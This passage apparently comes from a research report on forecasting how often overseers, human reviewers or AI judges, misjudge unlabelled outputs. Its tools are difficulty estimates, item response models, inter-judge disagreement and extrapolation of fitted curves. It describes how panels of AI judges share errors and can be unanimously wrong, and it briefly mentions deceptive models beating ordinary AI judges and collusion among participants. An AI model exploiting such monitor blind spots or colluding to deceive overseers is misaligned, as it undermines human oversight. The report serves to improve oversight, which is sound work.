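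Uncalibrated ratings can also be wrong on average. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten language models to rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with official difficulties from a three-parameter model, converted to the same scale. Rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across the models, using the best of up to eight prompts for each. Every model rated the questions too easy on average, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Three points on this scale equal two units of b. For the overseer in the table, mistaking a difficulty of 2 for 0 would raise the forecast from 59% to 91%.

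Always predicting the average difficulty gave a typical error of 1.19 points, lower than any model achieved. The lowest among the models was 1.40, from a small Llama model that rated nearly everything close to the middle and ranked the questions poorly. When Brant and colleagues added a constant to each model's ratings to remove its average error, the typical errors were still between 1.57 and 2.17 points, and large errors remained on the hardest quarter of the questions. With a correlation of 0.37, even ideal rescaling would make the typical error only about 7% lower than always predicting the average. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025 and saw diagrams only as text descriptions, so current models might do better.

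### Predicting the difficulty of agent tasks

Long tasks for AI agents resemble the work that laboratories most want to oversee. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) studied 5,230 such tasks from 17 benchmarks, covering software engineering, web navigation, cybersecurity and other fields. They fitted the one-parameter model to the successes and failures of 497 agents, then tried to predict each task's difficulty from information available before any agent attempted it. Their features included the task's length and structure, a numerical summary of its meaning, and how uncertain several models were about each successive word of a written attempt to reason through the task.

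Predictions for new tasks from familiar benchmarks (those in the training data) had a rank correlation of 0.399 with fitted difficulty. When the researchers left an entire benchmark out of the training data, the correlation on that benchmark averaged 0.225. In a separate comparison of regression methods, a random forest did best on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but worst on unfamiliar ones (0.130). Linear regression fell less, from 0.451 to 0.295. An evaluator who chooses a method by its accuracy on known-answer items may therefore choose one that transfers badly.

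These figures also leave out overall difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer predicted how hard each task was relative to others in the same benchmark, so a correlation of 0.225 shows some success at ordering tasks by difficulty within an unfamiliar benchmark, but not whether that benchmark is harder overall than the familiar ones. Forecasting an overseer's accuracy requires both the relative difficulty of the tasks and the overall difficulty of the benchmark.

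The researchers also warn against AUC, a popular measure of predictive accuracy. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where the score is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. Using the fitted difficulties gave an AUC of 0.937. Giving every task the same difficulty gave 0.715, because able agents succeed more often, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty gave 0.806. A method that can't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark can therefore reach an AUC of 0.8. Comparing predicted difficulties directly with fitted ones is safer.

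Predictions can overstate difficulty too. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that writes analysis tasks for AI agents from public documents in finance and other professions. A language model without tools screens each task for difficulty, using the source excerpts and the form of the required answer but not the answer itself. It estimates the shortest route a professional could take and scores features such as the depth of reasoning and the need to reconcile sources. In one experiment, the researchers added further layers of reasoning to six finance tasks that the model which wrote them could already solve. The screen predicted success rates of 17% to 78%, but the task-writing model's core conclusion was correct in all 12 runs. Even if its true success rate had been 78% on every task, the chance of 12 correct conclusions in 12 independent runs would have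 been only about 5%.

Six tasks is a small sample, and a core conclusion is easier to get right than a full answer. Still, Chen and colleagues concluded that their screen ordered tasks well but underestimated how often models would succeed. They then built tasks around five kinds of judgement that the model had previously got wrong, such as applying exact thresholds to rounded figures. These were the first new tasks on which the model got the core conclusion wrong. Evaluators may therefore get better features from a record of overseers' actual mistakes than from a general idea of what makes work complicated.

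Predicted difficulties can be too high or too low overall, and their imperfect correlation with the true difficulties pulls predictions for the hardest items towards the average. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a predicted difficulty is cautious.

### Borrowing difficulty from other respondents

An evaluator can also estimate an item's difficulty from how other respondents do on it, rather than from its content. These estimates will have their own zero and unit, so the overseers and the other respondents first need to judge the same known-answer items. The evaluator can then fit a line that converts difficulties for the other respondents into difficulties for the overseers, and apply it to the unlabelled items. Because this line is a regression, it pulls estimates for extreme items towards the average unless the two groups agree closely about which items are hard.

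Exam developers are interested in simulated examinees because new questions have answer keys but no human responses yet. Unlabelled items have no key, so nobody can score other respondents' answers to them, but the respondents' confidence can still be used to estimate difficulty. Xiong and colleagues had 13 language models answer the medical questions and recorded the probabilities they gave to each option. The probability of the correct answer correlated with difficulty at 0.33 on the physicians' exam and 0.39 on the other. The gap between the two most probable options, which can be measured without a key, correlated with difficulty about as strongly. These figures come from the best model for each signal on the training data, so they are somewhat inflated. Disagreement among the overseers is a related signal.

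Planting a known error in an unlabelled output, as Litvak did with psychology papers, would also make scoring possible. But this would measure how hard the planted error is to notice, which may have little to do with how hard it is to notice any error already there.

Simulated examinees also have to resemble the people they stand in for. Zhou and colleagues compared eight language model configurations with 536 students who had answered 15 questions on subtracting fractions. Gemini 3.0 Flash in reasoning mode, given no description of the students, simulated 536 strong students of very similar ability. Their average ability was 1.35 human standard deviations above the real average, with a spread of only 0.22. Item difficulties fitted to the simulated answers had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real difficulties.

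The researchers then gave each simulated student a profile listing which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the student had mastered. With random profiles, the correlation rose to 0.86. It reached 0.90 when each profile appeared as often as it did among the real students, though estimating those frequencies required human answers to the same 15 questions. Even then, the order was nearly correct but the difficulty values had sizeable errors, typically 0.90 units. Profiles didn't help every model, and Qwen 3.5 27B's correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.42 with random profiles. Fraction subtraction also has an unusually well-mapped set of skills, and nobody has a comparable list for judging novel research.

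Training can make the simulation more faithful. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) trained small Llama models on real students' answers to 49 reading questions and 50 programming problems, then trained them further to prefer answers whose scores are likely, under an item response model, for a student of the stated ability. With a prompt alone, the 3-billion-parameter model's scores had almost no correlation with the ability it was asked to simulate. After training, the correlations were 0.77 on reading and 0.56 on programming. The resulting difficulty predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67 and 0.39, compared with 0.49 and −0.04 for a language model trained to predict difficulty directly from the text. These figures are uncertain because each dataset has only about 50 items.

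The simulation overstated the difficulty of reading questions that called for higher-order thinking, such as summarising the main idea of a passage. Even when the model was supposed to write as a very able student, it often listed facts from the passage without summarising it. Weak respondents can't show which hard items a stronger overseer would get right. Scarlatos and colleagues also used a second language model to score the simulated answers. On unlabelled items, that scorer would be another overseer whose accuracy nobody can measure.

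### Human ratings of difficulty

Experts can rate an item's difficulty without answering it, but earlier research summarised by Zhou and colleagues found that such ratings agreed only moderately with actual difficulty for examinees. Human ratings seem to predict difficulty for AI even less well. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the one-parameter model to six benchmarks, each with results from more than 4,000 language models. They compared the fitted difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and question and answer lengths.

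Most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, followed by 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on the simpler GSM8K word problems. Neither feature was reliable elsewhere. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at −0.08 on MATH, and answer length at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With so many models per question, noise in the fitted difficulties can't explain much of the weakness, but some of the human scales are coarse, which limits how high the correlations could go.

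Using difficulty estimates from one group of models to predict another group's accuracy worked better. Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that were not used in the fit, and the models' accuracy fell steadily as fitted difficulty rose. A laboratory with AI overseers can therefore reasonably use other models' responses for a first estimate of difficulty, as long as it has some way to score them. There is less reason for confidence with human reviewers, because Lalor and colleagues reported a looser match between item difficulty for humans and for neural networks.

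### Which cases are hard for people and for models to judge

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* offers more direct evidence, because its participants were judging outputs. Eight people, three of them experts, and 17 small open-weight language models rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Counting each summary once per quality gives 6,400 cases.

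The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to the human and model ratings. It predicts the log-odds of a rating of k + 1 rather than k as

θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

Here θ is the summary's overall quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the quality being rated, and τ_k is the threshold between the two ratings. The fitted model gives an expected rating for every rater and case. The researchers defined a case's "residual hardness" as the average distance between its actual and expected ratings. If the expected rating is 4 for each of three raters and they give 5, 4 and 2, the distances are 1, 0 and 2, and the residual hardness is 1.

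People and language models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.371) but barely on which cases were hard to judge (0.089). Among better judges, the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation between people and models rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for hardness. Removing raters who fitted the item response model badly, or fitting people and language models together, left the correlation for hardness between 0.07 and 0.11.

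Models and people also struggled with different kinds of judgement. The researchers called a case hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. By this definition, 75% of consistency cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. For fluency and relevance, the two groups' figures were almost the same. The researchers suggest that checking a summary against its source is demanding for models, while people may apply more varied standards to coherence.

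Residual hardness mostly reflects disagreement that the model can't explain, but it can also reflect a poor fit. It is not the difficulty b of an item response model, and it doesn't measure how often judges are wrong, because the ratings have no answer key. If all the raters made the same mistake, the model could attribute their low ratings to low quality, and the case would look easy. Residual hardness probably also contains a good deal of chance variation, especially with three or eight human raters. If its reliability were 0.3 in each group, two groups that found exactly the same cases hard would correlate at only about 0.3. Chance can't easily explain the large and opposite gaps for consistency and coherence, though.

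The study therefore undermines one common reason for trusting difficulty estimated from models, that the models agree with people about quality, but it doesn't prove that such estimates are useless for forecasting human error. If difficulties based on real errors were also correlated at only 0.09, items 3 standard deviations harder than average for people would be predicted, on average, to be only 0.02 standard deviations harder than an ordinary item.

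Before using difficulty estimates from models to predict human error, a laboratory can have its reviewers and the models judge the same known-answer items, score the verdicts, and compare the two sets of difficulties. It should make the comparison separately for correct and flawed outputs and for each kind of judgement, since a single conversion from model to human difficulty could overstate how hard it is for people to check facts and understate how hard it is for them to judge coherence. If the two sets agree poorly, there is little reason to expect the models' results to show which unlabelled items people will misjudge.

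## Inferring difficulty from disagreement among overseers

Overseers' verdicts on unlabelled items can't be marked, but how much the overseers agree still gives some information about difficulty. If fifteen reviewers all accept one data analysis and split eight to seven over another, the second is probably harder to judge. A statistical model can treat the correct verdicts as unknowns and estimate them together with the overseers' abilities and the items' difficulties. This requires several overseers to judge the same items, but it doesn't require content features or a second group of respondents.

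### The alternating algorithm

The version that Wullschleger and colleagues tested on data labellers works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer key.
2. Score the overseers against this key, and adjust the abilities and difficulties to fit the scores better.
3. Use the new abilities and difficulties to recalculate the probability that each output is acceptable.
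4. Use those probabilities as the answer key, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Step 3 weights each verdict by the overseer's chance of being right. In the one-parameter model, if correct and flawed outputs are equally common, a verdict to accept adds θ − b to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the output is acceptable, and a verdict to reject subtracts the same amount. Suppose two reviewers of ability 2 accept an analysis of difficulty 0, and three of ability 0.5 reject it. The log-odds are 2 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the analysis has a 92% probability of being acceptable even though most reviewers rejected it. In the next round, the two abler reviewers each get 92% of the credit for a correct verdict and the other three each get 8%, so the estimated abilities move further apart.

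Wullschleger and colleagues give each labeller a starting ability between −1 and 1 based on how often the labeller agreed with the majority, so ability at first measures only conformity. They give an item a higher starting difficulty the more its labels varied. In later rounds, the method can reject the majority's answer on particular items, but mainly by giving more weight to labellers who agreed with the majority on other items.

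The approach goes back to GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced in 2009 in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. GLAD multiplies ability by easiness where the standard models subtract difficulty from ability:

P = σ(αβ)

Here α is the labeller's ability and 1/β is the item's difficulty. A labeller of ability 2 has an 88% chance of being right when β = 1 and a 55% chance when β = 0.1. As difficulty rises, the chance approaches 50% but never falls below it, unless α is negative, in which case the labeller is more likely to be wrong than right on every item. The one-parameter model has no such limit, and gives an overseer of ability 2 a 12% chance of being right on an item of difficulty 4.

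In one test, 20 online workers labeled the smiles in 160 photographs as genuine or social, a hard task even for specialists. GLAD's inferred labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote.

### Tests against withheld expert answers

Wullschleger and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the standard logistic models in this role, using six datasets with both ordinary annotators' labels and true labels confirmed by experts. They fitted each model once with the expert labels as the answer key and once with the annotators' labels alone, then measured the correlation between the two sets of estimates.

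| Dataset | Task | Labels per item | Accuracy of the majority | Average accuracy of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGenres | Genre of a music clip | 4.2 | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Dopanim | Species of lookalike animals | 5.0 | 80.8% | 65.6% |
| SentimentPolarity | Tone of a film review | 5.6 | 88.5% | 77.1% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 10.0 | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR10N | Object in a small image | 3.0 | 91.2% | 82.1% |
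| CIFAR10H | Object in a small image | 51.4 | 99.2% | 94.9% |

The ability estimates agreed well under all three models on every dataset except CIFAR10N. Agreement between difficulty estimates was lower and less consistent, and it was weak on CIFAR10H with the two- and three-parameter models. Discrimination was harder to recover than ability, and the floor was the hardest to recover.

Surprisingly, these failures came on the two datasets where the majority was most often right. The likely reason is that annotators differed less in ability. The standard deviation of their accuracies was only about 6 percentage points on both CIFAR datasets, compared with 12 to 24 on the others. Another likely reason on CIFAR10H is that nearly everyone labelled nearly every image correctly, which left few errors from which to estimate difficulty.

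Item response models, including versions that let annotators confuse some classes more than others, gave the best labels on four of the six datasets, though by small margins. The largest gain over majority vote was on MusicGenres, where the one-parameter model raised the F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy, from 0.69 to 0.80. On CIFAR10H, majority vote left almost no room for improvement.

This is good evidence that the method can rank overseers, but a forecast also needs difficulty estimates that are right on average, and correlations can't show that. Both fits used the same annotators' labels, so chance patterns in those labels raise the correlation. The majority was also right on about 70% or more of the items in every dataset, so the results don't show how the method performs on a batch of items that most overseers get wrong.

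### Why the data fit a reversed answer key equally well

The one- and two-parameter models always have a second solution, because reversing every answer in the key and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. Suppose an overseer of ability 2 judges an acceptable output of difficulty −1. The one-parameter model gives a σ(3) = 95% chance that the overseer accepts it. In the reversed version, the output is flawed, the ability is −2 and the difficulty is 1. The overseer then has a σ(−3) = 5% chance of being right, which is still a 95% chance of accepting the output. We therefore cannot determine from any number of verdicts alone whether the panel is competent or gets nearly everything backwards.

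Wullschleger and colleagues choose between the two by starting from the majority vote. They argue that the algorithm would probably reach the reversed solution only if more than half the labels were wrong, and that such data would be uninformative anyway. The second claim is too strong, because verdicts that are wrong 70% of the time are as useful as verdicts that are right 70% of the time if the evaluator knows to reverse them. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) instead constrains the model so that every rater is more likely to label an item positive when it is positive than when it is negative. For overseers, this means being more likely to approve an acceptable output than a flawed one.

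Han and colleagues also gave each rater separate accuracies for positive and negative items. On five dentists' ratings of about 4,000 dental X-rays, this predicted left-out ratings much better than a single accuracy did. Adding a floor didn't help. The result supports fitting correct and flawed outputs separately, even when nobody knows which are which.

With known-answer items, the evaluator can test the direction of the solution instead of assuming it. The evaluator mixes these items, unmarked, into the panel's work and fixes their answers when fitting the model. Whitehill and colleagues call fixing the answers "clamping". Suppose an overseer judges nine of ten such items correctly. If the original solution gives the overseer a 90% chance of judging each item correctly and the reversed solution gives 10%, the results are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely under the original.

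Items with known answers settle which verdicts are correct only for other items that behave like them. Suppose the known answers have fixed the abilities of five overseers at 1, and all five accept an unlabelled output. The output could be acceptable with a difficulty of −0.7, or flawed with a difficulty of 2.7. Either way, each overseer has an 85% chance of accepting it, so the verdicts fit both explanations equally well. The known answers rule out reversing the whole answer key, but not reversing the answer to this one item. If the overseers differed in ability, the abler ones would be more likely to dissent on a hard item, but this pattern can't appear when the verdicts are unanimous.

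The choice then depends on the prior for difficulty. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives odds of about 12 to 1 that the five unanimous verdicts are right, but raising the mean to 2 gives about the same odds that they are wrong. An evaluator who chose the unlabelled items because they seem hard can't assume a mean of 0, and can't work out the right mean from the verdicts.

### When most of the panel is wrong

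Suppose the five overseers of ability 1 then judge two-way items on which each is right 30% of the time. The flawed outputs may look more convincing than the sound ones. In the one-parameter model, these items have a difficulty of 1.85. Even if the overseers' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 84% of the items. All five are wrong on 16.8% of them (0.7⁵) and all five are right on 0.24% (0.3⁵), so the panel is unanimously wrong about 69 times as often as it is unanimously right.

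The table shows the values the algorithm converges to when it starts from the majority vote. Abilities are fixed at 1, and the prior on difficulty has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Split of verdicts | Share of items | How often the majority is right | Model's probability that the majority is right | Estimated difficulty | Forecast accuracy of each overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 1.4% | 99.98% | −0.7 | 85% |
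| 4 to 1 | 39% | 7% | 97% | −0.1 | 76% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 30% | 62% | 0.5 | 62% |

The model's confidence is highest on the items where the majority is most often wrong, and it rates the unanimous ones as easy. Across the batch, estimated difficulty averages close to 0 and forecast accuracy averages 71%, more than twice the true accuracy. Collecting more items of the same kind would not help, and adding overseers would make things worse because the majority would be wrong even more often.

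Like a model with a floor of 0.5, GLAD can't represent an item that an overseer with positive ability is more likely to get wrong than right. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2015) uses a more flexible model in which each item has its own tendency to attract particular labels, so it can represent an item that draws every labeller to the same wrong answer. But the model penalises strong tendencies, so if the labellers seem competent on other items, it will usually treat a unanimous label as correct.

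### How often overseers share errors

The errors in that example were independent. If the five overseers always gave the same verdict, they would be unanimously wrong on 70% of the items, and those items would all look easy. Real panels fall somewhere between these two cases.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The answer key was the majority label of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. By the formula for correlated votes, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even with access to the correct answers, methods that weight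 judges by accuracy or model their individual error patterns closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and an independent one.

Kohli attributes only 7% of that gap to some items being harder than others, or 13.5% when the items are divided more finely. This probably understates the role of difficulty, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and people and models often struggle with different items. An item response model with a separate difficulty for each item could account for more of the shared errors, but identifying those errors would require an answer key.

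When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this happened about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for legal questions. In that study, the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

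Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that chose the better of two responses. The errors of ten small open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between frontier judges' errors and small judges' errors was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the panel's evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A mixed panel should therefore give a joint model more disagreement to use, though its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges alone.

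People also share errors, but apparently less than models do. Kohli estimated that the human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

How reliable a unanimous answer is depends heavily on the task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimous on 85% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and was right on 99.5% of those. Models that get a mathematics problem wrong tend to give different wrong answers, so they seldom agree on one. On two benchmarks of science and general knowledge, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time. An accept-or-reject verdict has only one wrong option, so overseers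 who misjudge the same item always agree with each other, even when the work they are judging is mathematical.

Agreement can also be less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three standard benchmarks, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On the much harder MedXpertQA, the candidates still agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. An algorithm that started from the majority answer would class most of these questions as easy, with known answers. Calibrating on the three standard benchmarks would have done little to reveal the problem, since most unanimous answers there were right.

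Overseers' verdicts also become dependent on one another when the overseers confer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of debate among language models removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the convergence came from the models reconsidering their answers and seeing one another's labels, and the arguments added little. A laboratory inferring difficulty from disagreement should therefore record each overseer's verdict before that overseer sees anyone else's.

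### What label-free methods can repair

Several methods judge answers without a key by comparing models with one another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, pass one model's answer to a second model and score disagreement by how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a wrong answer had a higher disagreement score than a right one 73% of the time on average. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, because it is low when the model is confidently wrong. The second model can catch such errors only if it doesn't share them, so this method helps detect one overseer's mistakes but not those shared by the whole panel.

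Peer prediction addresses dishonesty. In the method from *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a participant earns a reward if its answer helps a third model, the "expert", predict another participant's answer. If seeing the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 40% to 60%, the reward is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant expects to gain by deviating, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs, though the result holds approximately without this assumption if the pool is large and varied. In their experiments, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with experts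 more than 100 times smaller than the participants.

An overseer who is honestly mistaken can still score well, because a common mistake is a good predictor of other people's answers. In a talk on the work, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to show how predictions can sometimes expose a common mistake. The audience has to say how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows the correct answer can guess that most people will say 3, but those who say 3 don't expect anyone to say 4. A laboratory could ask its reviewers to predict their colleagues' verdicts, and give more weight to those who predict well and are hard to predict. Exposing a mistake this way requires at least one reviewer to recognize it. The talk also lists protection against collusion among participants as an unsolved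 problem.

Fitting an item response model to peer-prediction scores doesn't recover the difficulty needed to forecast overseer error. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) fits such a model to scores for about 30 AI agents in each of three fields. With a third of the scores, the model ranked the agents almost exactly as it did with all of them. It separated faithful agents from problematic ones well in summarisation and translation, but much less well in peer review, the field closest to an overseer's work. The model's difficulty parameter measures how far an item lowers the agents' mutual-information scores, so an item can have low difficulty even when every agent is wrong about it.

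Shared errors are easier to find with information from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which judges err together, though this can reveal only the kinds of mistake that the examples provoke. *Unanimously Wrong* describes retrieving documents that count against a unanimous answer and then asking the question again. This changed 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones, whereas telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Because wrong answers changed more often after retrieval, a changed answer is a useful reason to recheck an item and its estimated difficulty. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence of correctness, since at least 73% of wrong answers also stayed the same.

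## Extending the curve beyond the hardest known-answer item

Suppose a laboratory has estimated the difficulty, b*, of an unlabelled analysis from its content or from other respondents, and b* is higher than the difficulty of any known-answer item. The forecast is the height of the fitted curve at b*, so it depends on the shape of the curve in a region where the laboratory has no data.

### Two curves that agree up to difficulty 2

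Take one reviewer who has judged known-answer items with difficulties from −2 to 2. Curve A is the three-parameter model with an ability of 1.5, a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 0.5:

P = 0.5 + 0.5σ(1.5 − b)

Curve B has no floor, and its log-odds fall in a straight line as difficulty rises:

P = σ(2.35 − 0.85b)

This is the two-parameter model with a discrimination of 0.85 and an ability of about 2.8.

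| Difficulty (b) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| −1 | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| 0 | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 25.9% |

Up to difficulty 2, the curves differ by at most about 3 percentage points. At difficulty 4, curve A predicts that the reviewer will be right 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. Curve B predicts 26%, in which case the laboratory would do better to reverse the reviewer's verdicts. Which curve is right depends on whether this reviewer guesses when items are too hard or falls for persuasive mistakes, and results on easier items provide almost no evidence about that.

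More results from the same range of difficulty would hardly help. Suppose the reviewer judges 300 known-answer items, 60 at each whole-number difficulty from −2 to 2, and curve A is the true one. The results would typically favour A over B by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 5,500 items spread over the same range, or about 17 items of difficulty 4. A small number of hard known-answer items can therefore do more to distinguish two curves than thousands of easier ones, though another pair of curves could agree up to difficulty 4 and differ above it.

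This comparison makes a wrong curve seem easier to detect than it is, because it assumes that both curves place the items at the same difficulties. The software actually estimates the difficulties too, which gives a wrong curve more room to fit. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) notes that when analysts fit a symmetric curve to asymmetric data, shifts in the ability scale or the item parameters can compensate for the mismatch. So a good fit inside the calibration range is weak evidence for the curve's shape outside it.

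Even very large datasets may not determine the curve's shape. *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* compared 11 models on the 2009 results of PISA, the international survey of school students' skills. The preferred curve depended on the subject and on the criterion used to weigh fit against complexity. Adding a floor to the two-parameter model did not notably improve the fit. Yet the floor is the main difference between curves A and B, and it accounts for most of the gap between their forecasts at difficulty 4.

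### How uncertainty grows with distance

If the evaluator accepts a curve without a floor, the uncertainty in its forecast is easy to derive. The log-odds at b* are α − βb*, where α is the log-odds on an item of difficulty 0 and β is the amount they fall for each unit of difficulty. Both are estimates, and their errors are usually correlated. The standard rule for the variance of a difference gives

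Var(α − βb*) = Var(α) + b*²Var(β) − 2b*Cov(α, β)

Because of the b*² term, an error in the slope matters more the further the evaluator extrapolates. The variance is smallest at b₀ = Cov(α, β)/Var(β), near the middle of the informative data. Far from that point, the standard error grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it.

For curve B and the 300 items above, Var(α) is about 0.0625, Var(β) is 0.0275 and the covariance is 0.0286. At b* = 4 the variance is 0.0625 + 16 × 0.0275 − 8 × 0.0286 = 0.274, so the standard error is 0.52. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.71. To get a 95% interval, the evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on the log-odds scale, then converts both ends to probabilities.

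| Difficulty (b*) | Forecast from curve B | Standard error of the log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.18 | 76% to 86% |
| 2 | 66% | 0.24 | 54% to 75% |
| 3 | 45% | 0.37 | 28% to 63% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.52 | 11% to 49% |

Curve A's forecast of 54% at difficulty 4 is outside the last interval. The formula covers errors in α and β but assumes that the log-odds fall in a straight line, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the line is the wrong shape. Collecting more items in the same range would narrow the interval around 26% and make a wrong forecast look more certain.

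The intervals also leave out uncertainty about b*, the item's difficulty. If the estimate of b* has a standard error of s, independent of the errors in the curve, the variance increases by (β² + Var(β))s². With s = 1, that adds 0.75 to the variance of 0.274, and the interval at difficulty 4 widens to between 5% and 72%. Nearly three-quarters of the variance then comes from uncertainty about b*. Across a large batch, independent errors in b* partly cancel out, but a shared error, such as underestimating the difficulty of every item, does not.

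If chance makes some known-answer items look harder than they are, the fitted curve will usually be too flat and predict too much success on very hard items. The verdicts may also contain less information than the same number of independent verdicts would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated attempts by AI models at the same software tasks. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An evaluator who asks one AI overseer for eight verdicts on each item and treats them as independent will report intervals that are too narrow.

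### The same problem in measurements of AI ability

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed data from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and for each AI model it fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of that time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula is curve B with the logarithm of time in place of b, although the models here are doing tasks rather than judging outputs. The strongest models are now near the end of the range that the tasks cover. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6,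 with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) fitted about a dozen curves to the same results. For Opus 4.6, then the model nearest the end of the range, reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Several of these curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well.

A few failures on easy items can raise a logistic curve's predictions on hard ones. In a test from its January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) replaced every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, and the model's estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. METR explained that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom separately. A curve steep enough to describe the long tasks gives almost no chance of failure on very short ones, so a few failures there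 flatten the whole curve and raise it at the hard end. By the same mechanism, a reviewer who carelessly misjudges two or three trivial analyses could get a higher predicted accuracy on the hardest ones. Setting the curve's ceiling slightly below 1 reduces this effect, and METR tried a ceiling of 0.995.

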